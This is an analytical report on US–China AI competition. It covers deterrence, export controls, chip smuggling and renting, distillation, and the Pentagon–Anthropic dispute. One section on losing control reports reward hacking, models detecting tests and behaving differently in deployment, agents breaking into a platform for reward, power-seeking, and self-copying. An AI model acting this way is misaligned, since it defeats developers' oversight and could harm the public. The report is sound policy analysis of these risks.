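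Cyberattacks could make leaders either more cautious or less. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks they may make war slightly less likely, because generals who suspect that an enemy has broken into their systems will be less sure that their own attack would work. Rendall and colleagues worry that if each side has secretly broken into the other's networks and neither suspects a breach of its own, both may enter a confrontation expecting to win.

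Sarah Kreps, who makes the most optimistic case, argues that the danger comes mainly from the period before AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have and assume the worst. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. Racing through it could therefore make the world more stable, as long as each side could see roughly how far along the other was. AGI might then help in a crisis, for example by forecasting how Beijing would interpret sanctions or how a blockade might escalate.

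This argument requires a good deal of openness during a race, when both sides have the strongest reasons for secrecy. Kreps recognizes this and suggests that governments could reveal a little at a time, by publishing tests and disclosing how much compute they use. Her essay also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which looks far too long given progress since 2025. A quick arrival would shorten the uncertain period, as Kreps wants, but would leave less time to develop the openness that is supposed to make speed safe.

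Governments that can see each other's progress have less reason to attack out of exaggerated fear. But the race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that this knowledge can create a different danger, because a leading government that learns its rival is close behind may decide it has no time for another month of safety tests.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to strike back. A country that can lose most of its missiles in a surprise attack and still destroy several of the attacker's cities has what strategists call a secure second strike. Submarines, mobile launchers and scattered bombers provide it because they are hard to find.

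AI could threaten this ability in three ways. It might find submarines and launchers in huge amounts of sensor data, coordinate a missile defence good enough to stop the few weapons that survived a first strike, or break into the networks that carry launch orders. A state that could do any of these reliably could threaten a nuclear rival at little risk to itself. In the two-state game, this is the most obvious way for L to become very large.

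Fearon argues that none of the ways to disarm a nuclear state is likely to work well enough. An attacker must find and destroy many hidden weapons at nearly the same moment, using thousands of components that all have to work, and it cannot test the complete plan. The defender can add decoys, choose movements at random and disconnect important computers from outside networks.

If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, its chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37 percent. The launchers are not independent if one weakness could disable many of them, which is why an attack on the command network is more worrying than better tracking. Fearon argues that such an attack would probably cause only a temporary failure. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender restored contact.

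A perfect missile defence would be even harder to build, because the other side could bypass it. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A desperate state could smuggle a bomb into a harbour. Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

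If nuclear deterrence survives, the prize for winning the race is smaller than many people think. The United States has an economy hundreds of times larger than North Korea's and still cannot safely invade it. Fearon argues that a country made enormously rich by AGI likewise could not conquer a rival with a secure nuclear force. He compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, and the weaker side may bid higher because it cares more about the outcome.

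This argument is convincing about the conquest of the United States or China, but less helpful on Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack. Overall, though, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because attacking troops have to expose themselves to take ground. Even if nuclear arsenals protect American and Chinese cities, a lead in AI could still decide who controls Taiwan, which both countries consider important.

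China also has more reason for concern than Russia because its arsenal is much smaller. An American advance in tracking or missile defence that left Russia with hundreds of surviving warheads might leave China with only a handful. China's new silos and its preparations to launch on warning would make sense as a response to that fear, although China has other reasons for both.

Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of a first strike can be dangerous even if the strike would fail. A government that doubts its missiles will survive may fire them sooner in a crisis, or let a computer decide whether to fire. The Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to help it retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Fearon partly agrees. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but expects costly and sometimes risky efforts to restore deterrence, and more danger from mutual fear during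 a crisis.

Rendall and colleagues disagree more deeply with Fearon about superintelligence. They cite the view that people who try to predict its limits may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans could defeat them. Fearon objects that we can't discuss policy sensibly if we are free to imagine AI doing anything. Superintelligence would also be a poor reason to race, since nobody could trust even their own government with it. Fearon's case is better supported for the AI that armed forces can plan for now, but neither side has any evidence about AI far beyond human ability.

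### Losing control of AI built in haste

An AI system could act against the country that built it, which the dreadnoughts of Britain and Germany could not do. Rendall and colleagues consider this the main difference between an AI race and earlier ones. A country can still lose the race or fight a war over it, but it can also win and then fail to control what it has built.

Developers train a model by rewarding the behaviour they want, but the model may learn to get the reward in some other way. A coding model, for example, can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. A model may also behave well in training for reasons that nobody understands, and then behave differently in use. Testing does not fully solve this, because the most advanced models can often detect tests. Rendall and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform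 for sharing AI models, as an example of systems breaking their rules in pursuit of a reward. The concern about superintelligence is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and without an off switch.

How likely this is remains disputed. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The respondents may be no better than anyone else at predicting something new. But even an unlikely danger can matter a great deal if it could result in human extinction.

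A race makes the problem worse by reducing the time for safety research and giving laboratories reasons to keep their methods secret. It also gives more influence to the least cautious developer, because a single reckless project could cause a disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind. In Armstrong's model, such officials would have an enmity close to 1, the value at which a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

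Some evidence suggests that AI companies are already rushing. Brundage notes that they used to hold back some finished models for many months, but by 2025 they generally gave outside testers only days or weeks. Better testing methods may explain part of the change. But if they explained all of it, companies should also have been fixing more known faults before release, and Brundage sees little sign of that.

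Armed forces have a strong interest in weapons that work, but this does not always keep them from taking the worst shortcuts. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. In April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. Investigators could study the wreckage and learn how to fly the Osprey more safely, but there might be no second attempt if an AI model had copied itself to computers around the world.

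Some people see the risk of losing control as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a clear American lead would provide time to slow down at the critical moment and get safety right. Armstrong's model gives this argument some support, since in the model a team with a larger lead chooses more safety. But the United States would have to gain such a lead without provoking China into attacking or racing faster, and then be willing to give some of it up. Rendall and colleagues doubt both, and note that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would do what its makers intended.

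They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. Its government does not talk or act in public as if it were, and they do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The belief that China is racing comes largely from American companies and officials, some of whom benefit from it. China could be working in secret, but even a mistaken belief can start a race. If Washington announces that it must win, Chinese leaders have reason to raise their estimate of p, and in the game with a military rival, any estimate above one in eight is enough to start a race.

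## Can the United States keep its lead by denying China chips and models?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's progress in AI by restricting its access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. China remains far behind in compute, but its companies have bought weaker chips legally, smuggled in better ones and rented many more abroad. American developers also accuse them of copying models. How much of a lead the controls can protect depends mainly on how well officials enforce them and how quickly China learns to make its own chips.

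### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. It rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence to be exported to China, as do some slower chips that pack their performance into a small area.

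BIS can review licence applications with a presumption of denial, which means it rejects almost all of them, or it can decide case by case. An administration can therefore open or close the Chinese market by changing how applications are reviewed, without changing the technical limit.

The foreign direct product rule extends American law to certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment, including the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines. In 2020 Washington used a version of this rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. CoCom, the Cold War committee, had no such power and depended on each member government to refuse a sale.

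The case for controls is strongest for chipmaking machines, as it was for machine tools in the Cold War. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan added controls on some older equipment. But many other machines remain legal to sell to China. A House committee found that the country is still the world's largest market for chipmaking equipment (ChinaTechNews, *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial*, 2026).

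### From near-ban to licensed sales

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just under the limits. The October 2022 rule covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. BIS closed that gap a year later. Nvidia then made the H20, which has only about 15 percent of the H100's processing power but faster memory. When a language model answers questions, the chip running it often spends more time waiting for data from memory than doing arithmetic, so the H20 was more useful than its processing power suggests.

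China legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s, while Huawei made about 200,000 of its own, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In April 2025 BIS began requiring licences for the H20 too. By then China had spent almost $18 billion on H20s, but together they had only as much processing power as 220,000 H100s.

In January 2025, its last month in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. One aim, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), was to keep the largest training projects in the United States and among trusted partners. American companies and several allies protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

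Trump then moved towards allowing sales. His administration allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, though China soon restricted imports of the chip. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. On 13 January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this as trading strict exclusion for managed access. The H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, fell within the new TPP ceiling of 21,000, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceeded it. For each chip, sellers could send China at most half the volume they had sold in the United States.

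The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20. Huawei did not plan to make a chip that matched the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

Records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November 2026 show that BIS approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to send to China under the new policy, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba and two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some recipients only after BIS had approved their licences. The New York Times found that BIS also cleared H200 sales to a company called New Matrix, whose registered address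 was empty.

Very few of the approved chips seem to have arrived, probably in part because Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. US records covering December 2025 to May 2026 mark the licences "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

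### Smuggling

Most smuggled chips reach China through companies elsewhere in Asia. A company in Malaysia, for example, orders servers for a data centre, and a broker sends some of them on to China, where it is legal to resell them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggling had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

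Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China. The first started with chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing or been sent to China, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second estimate multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold in a year, which gave about 700,000.

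The weakest step is the allowance for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumed that known cases were about a quarter of the total, partly because investigators detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

Two other kinds of evidence suggest that the smuggling is large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates from its data that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is enough power for roughly a million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range, although the *No Red Flags* estimate came later and the total may have grown.

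The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It imported at least 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the rest. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell to them.

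The case against people linked to the American server maker Supermicro is stronger because prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company in March 2026 with smuggling servers to China. A Bangkok company reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that these would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Comparing the order with the buyer's electricity supply could have revealed the problem before the servers shipped.

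### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use American chips without owning them. Until November 2026 a Chinese developer could generally rent any number of Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre, as long as neither the chips' owner nor the owner's parent company was headquartered in China. The developer sent its data over the internet and received a trained model back.

Renting compute may now be as important as smuggling. The Institute for Progress estimates that renting provides a quarter of China's AI compute, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). A forecast published in October, before the new rule, put the rented amount at a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in Russian by ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через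 облака* (2026).

American officials knew little about this market. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government cannot know how China uses rented compute unless cloud companies must verify their customers' identities. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS began mapping the rentals in August 2026, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

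The rule that took effect on 19 November came quickly by comparison. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, although BIS issued it. Its text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes three main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know that it will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.
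- Advanced chips need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. American companies that operate there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.
- Chip designers in restricted countries have fewer ways to persuade a foreign factory that their chip is not an advanced AI chip. In 2024 investigators had found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei processor, although TSMC could not legally supply Huawei.

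According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or the processing power of about 760 H100s. Data centres that work together count as one. The limit is strict for training, since GPT-4 needed about 25,000 chips in 2023, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. It is looser for running finished models, because separate copies of a model do not need to exchange much data. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres and use them to serve customers.

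The rule also depends on what exporters know. In American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely, so an exporter cannot ignore obvious signs. But a data centre may have hundreds of customers, some owned by Chinese companies through several layers of subsidiaries. The commentary published by ChinaTechNews objects that BIS still controls only the hardware, not its rental. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 to 22 in January, would give BIS power over rentals, but the Senate had not passed it by early December.

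### How much compute does China have?

If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's compute, the total at the end of 2025 was about 2 million. Epoch AI also puts the known smuggling cases, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, at a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. That implies 1.2 million from those two sources, and adding the 660,000 smuggled gives a similar total of nearly 1.9 million. Neither total includes rented compute. ChinaTalk includes it and reaches about 2.7 million by counting chips, and 2.8 million by estimating how much compute Chinese companies need.

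An H200 counts as about one H100 on Epoch AI's measure, which uses 8-bit arithmetic. If all 879,868 licensed chips were H200s, delivering them would raise the 2 million by 44 percent. This figure is rough because the licences cover AMD as well as Nvidia chips, and some qualifying AMD models are about 30 percent more powerful than an H200. The 40,000 H200s that Grunewald thinks have arrived would add only 2 percent.

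IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* gives a far larger estimate, that sales at the maximum BIS allows would increase China's processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected level for 2026. On a base of 2 million, that would take 5 million H200s, more than companies asked to sell, so IAPS probably started from a much smaller base. The paper's point about a single company is stronger. With 280,000 H200s, DeepSeek would have had as much compute as SpaceX's Colossus 2 had in March 2026.

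| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| All AI chips in China at the end of 2025 | About 2 million |
| H200s delivered under the new licences by November 2026 | About 40,000 |
| All licensed chips, if they were H200s | About 880,000 |
| Rented by Chinese companies abroad in 2026 | About 1 million |
| TPUs shipped by Broadcom, July to September 2026 | 2 million |

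The last row covers TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. By Epoch AI's count, TPUs alone added as much compute in three months as China had in total at the end of 2025.

If a quarter of China's compute is rented and a third of the rest is smuggled, the two make up half of the total, which is close to Grunewald's independent estimate of almost half. Better enforcement could therefore reduce China's compute much more than ending licenses for H200s, most of which have not arrived.

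### What stricter enforcement could achieve

Rhodium Group tested two policies in December 2026. It compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

In the transactional scenario, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies, which can monitor what the renters do. In the strict scenario, the government stops renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium Group thinks neither policy makes sense unless smuggling and unregulated renting end. It also varied how quickly China's own chip production grows.

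| American compute as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, slow growth in Chinese chips | 2030, fast growth in Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement would double the compute gap between the United States and China from its starting ratio of six to one. Chinese companies would have about 8 percent as much compute as the United States in 2027, compared with 14 percent in the transactional scenario. China could therefore run little more than half as many AI agents as in that scenario.

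By 2030, the size of the American lead depends at least as much on Chinese factories as on American policy. Under strict enforcement, the lead could be 17-fold if Chinese production grows slowly, but only fivefold if it grows quickly. The transactional policy also gives a fivefold lead if Chinese production grows slowly. So if denying chips made China's industry succeed and selling compute kept it weak, both policies would leave the United States with the same lead in 2030. Strict enforcement would still have given the United States a larger lead in 2027.

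If Chinese production grew slowly under both policies, strict enforcement would leave a 17-fold gap instead of a fivefold one. If it grew fast under both, the gap would be fivefold instead of threefold. Much of the argument over export controls is therefore about whether, and how much, they speed up Chinese chipmaking.

IFP estimated a much larger American advantage for 2026, 31-fold, counting only newly acquired compute and assuming no exports and no smuggling. This is a useful estimate of the most that controls could achieve, but China already has millions of H100-equivalents, and no government has ever stopped all smuggling.

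Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely waver between the two scenarios, because officials worry about Chinese retaliation and different advisers gain and lose influence with Trump. The United States might then suffer some of the drawbacks of both policies, since Beijing would keep building its own industry while Chinese companies went on using American chips.

### Copying and stealing models

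Chip controls do not stop a Chinese company from distilling an American model. To do this, the company sends the model a very large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers can include worked solutions to mathematics problems or the steps an agent took to fix a program. The company still needs chips to train its own model.

American companies forbid this in their terms of use, and Anthropic does not sell access in China, so developers there have to disguise their identities. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic favours strict controls and competes with these companies, but it also has the account records. In a report published in November, the House Select Committee on China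 described "industrial-scale fraud" against American developers.

DeepSeek has denied part of this. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in 2025, the company's researchers said they had not trained the model on reasoning examples from OpenAI. They acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained text written by other companies' models. Outsiders cannot fully check the denial because DeepSeek has not published its training data. Moonshot disputes separate allegations, based on Chinese financing documents, that it rents banned Nvidia servers inside China.

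Developers can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, limiting how much each customer can use the model and hiding the model's reasoning. They cannot prevent it completely while they sell access to the public, because a distiller's question can look like a student's. They could keep their best models private, but they would lose the customers who pay for the data centres.

Espionage could give China technology that companies don't show their customers. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the software that connects thousands of them. Ding had been secretly working with two Chinese companies. The defence argued that the documents were hardly secret because thousands of Google employees could open them. A spy might also steal a finished model. A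 trillion-parameter model stored at eight bits per parameter can fit on a hard drive that costs less than $100.

*US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a congressional hearing in June 2026 that stolen secrets had been instrumental in China's economic and military rise. The New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security has made getting around American controls on AI technology a national priority. Beijing regularly denies sponsoring theft and says Washington uses national security as an excuse to hold China back.

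Another witness, John Yang of the civic group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, called for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". His advice is both fair and practical. American laboratories employ many researchers who earned their first degrees in China, and a policy that treated all of them as possible spies might cause the United States to lose more knowledge than it protected.

### Do the controls buy time or waste leverage?

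Supporters of strict controls argue that chips are the part of AI that China finds hardest to replace. David Feith of the Hudson Institute notes that Nvidia's best chips could be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, also accounts for how many chips each company can make. It estimates that even if Huawei made 4 million AI chips in 2027, an assumption the paper considers very aggressive, Huawei would produce about 2 percent of Nvidia's total computing power.

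Some Chinese developers agree that limited access to chips holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

Supporters also argue that if Anthropic is right about self-improvement, an advantage in compute during the next two or three years could be worth more than a similar one in 2035. It would then matter little that controls helped Chinese chipmakers catch up later. But if self-improvement turns out to be gradual, the United States would have encouraged a competitor for little gain.

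The best evidence against the controls is that Chinese models are only three months behind American ones after four years of restrictions. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the restrictions bought time but pushed Chinese companies to find more efficient methods and build an industry that does not depend on the West. The gap is also small partly because enforcement has been weak. Chinese developers have trained models on smuggled, rented and legally purchased American chips, so the gap does not show how they would have done without those chips.

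Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance and that it would be better to keep China dependent on American chips. Dependence is valuable because Chinese engineers who write their programs for Nvidia chips have to do a lot of work to switch to Huawei's, and because Washington can threaten to cut off a supply only while China still uses it.

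But Beijing has shown little willingness to depend on American chips. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main controls, and it restricted imports of the H20 soon after Washington allowed them again. The newsletter AI Central blames Washington's repeated reversals, which it says taught Chinese planners that any American supply could be cut off. Whatever the cause, offering more chips now is unlikely to persuade Beijing to stop developing its own.

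The controls have probably sped up Chinese chipmaking somewhat. Huawei gained customers that would otherwise have bought Nvidia's chips and used their orders to improve its products. But it is short of advanced lithography machines and fast memory, and more orders cannot quickly fix either shortage. Huang wants to sell China chips, not the machines to make them. A government worried about Chinese self-reliance could therefore allow more chip sales while tightening the controls on equipment, though China might use the chips to train better models in the meantime.

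One bill before Congress, the SCALE Act, would take a middle course by letting American companies sell China a chip only once Chinese factories could make a comparable one in large enough quantities. This would let Nvidia compete with Huawei for customers without giving China chips it could not otherwise obtain. But officials would need a good estimate of Chinese production, and Chinese companies that wanted American chips would have a reason to hide shortages.

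The most immediate drawback of tighter controls is retaliation. In September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced much wider rare-earth controls, and the two governments then suspended both measures for a year. China may respond similarly to the November 2026 rule. The controls can also confirm Chinese leaders' belief that the United States wants to keep their country weak, which would make them less likely to trust an American promise of restraint.

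For the next two years, the case for stopping smuggling and limiting large-scale renting is stronger than the case for more licensed sales. Smuggling and renting provide about half of China's compute, which Huawei cannot replace soon. Chinese factories might be able to replace it by 2030, so controls on chipmaking machines will probably matter more than controls on chips. Even a 12-fold advantage in compute would not automatically strengthen the American armed forces, because private companies own nearly all of the compute and most of it serves civilian customers.

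## How can governments turn private AI into military strength?

Private companies build the most advanced AI, sell it around the world and decide how customers may use it. Unlike the chipmakers of the early 1960s, they do not depend on military orders. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. In February 2026 the company's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so the agreement would have accounted for less than 1 percent of it.

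A government that wants a private company's AI models for military use can buy them, threaten the company, control what it releases, or fund a national project. The US government has tried the first three and considered the fourth. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which develops technology jointly for civilian and military use, is supposed to avoid the problem of obtaining private technology for the military, but it works less smoothly than its name suggests.

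### From the third offset to Project Maven

In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced that the United States needed a third offset strategy. The first had relied on nuclear weapons and the second on precision weapons, but China and Russia now had precision weapons too. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, hoped to regain the advantage with AI and robots that worked alongside people. Private companies led in these technologies, so in 2015 the Pentagon opened an office in Silicon Valley to buy from start-ups.

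Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. The next year, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war". Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons. The project survived because other companies could do the same work. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

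By then the large AI companies had changed their minds about military work. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google removed its promise not to use AI for weapons in February 2025. That July, Google, OpenAI and xAI received Pentagon agreements the same size as Anthropic's. The war in Ukraine and competition with China had made military work more respectable in Silicon Valley, and the companies also wanted the government as a customer.

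### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda setting out an "AI-first" agenda, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The agenda centres on seven "Pace-Setting Projects". In one, Swarm Forge, military units and developers try out new ways of fighting with AI. Another, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to the department's 3 million personnel. The head of each project must demonstrate progress every month, and the first demonstrations were due in July, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

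The strategy also tries to speed up adoption through a "model parity" rule and a Barrier Removal Board. The rule is meant to give the military new models within 30 days of their public release, and Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* describes it as part of a push for wartime speed. The board can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI unless Congress has written that requirement into law (GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). Its waivers could remove useful tests as well as pointless paperwork.

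The Pentagon can pay companies to adapt AI for military use, but it has little influence over where the industry as a whole invests. For fiscal year 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, the first time it had given them a separate budget line. For 2027 it requested more than $50 billion for drones and autonomous warfare. By comparison, in early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion in a single year, mostly in data centres.

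Access to a model does not guarantee that people can use it well. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox on GenAI.mil. This is one person's estimate, but it illustrates why quick access to models may add less strength than the Pentagon hopes.

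### The dispute with Anthropic

Under the January strategy, officials also had to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. This requirement escalated an existing dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The agencies' terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations.

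In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its remaining limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to put government orders first.

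Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then said no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording and said its safeguards would still prevent the uses that worried Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater".

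The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the official in charge of its technology, said Anthropic had proposed that officers call the company for permission whenever they needed an exception. He also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael said the executive's questions made him doubt whether the software would keep working when the military needed it.

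Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled a kind of surveillance not anticipated in existing law. The company could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not change or switch off a model after delivering it. Amodei said the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

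The two sides were closer on policy than their language suggested, and mainly disagreed about who should set the limits. Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

Anthropic was right that "lawful" is a weak limit. Agencies can legally buy a great deal of data about Americans from commercial brokers, and most American restrictions on autonomous weapons are Pentagon policy, which a defence secretary can change. But the Pentagon also had a practical point, because if it used ten suppliers and each had its own list of forbidden uses, officers would have to keep track of all ten lists.

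### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each label in a different court.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 supply chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Against the Pentagon, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |
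| Next step | The government can appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She thought officials' behaviour showed that they did not really fear sabotage. Days before calling the company a risk, Hegseth had threatened to treat it as essential to national security. The day after Hegseth formally designated it a risk, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

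These facts make the fear harder to believe, but they do not prove it false, because a department can want a product and still distrust the company that makes it. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but objected to the penalties it had added.

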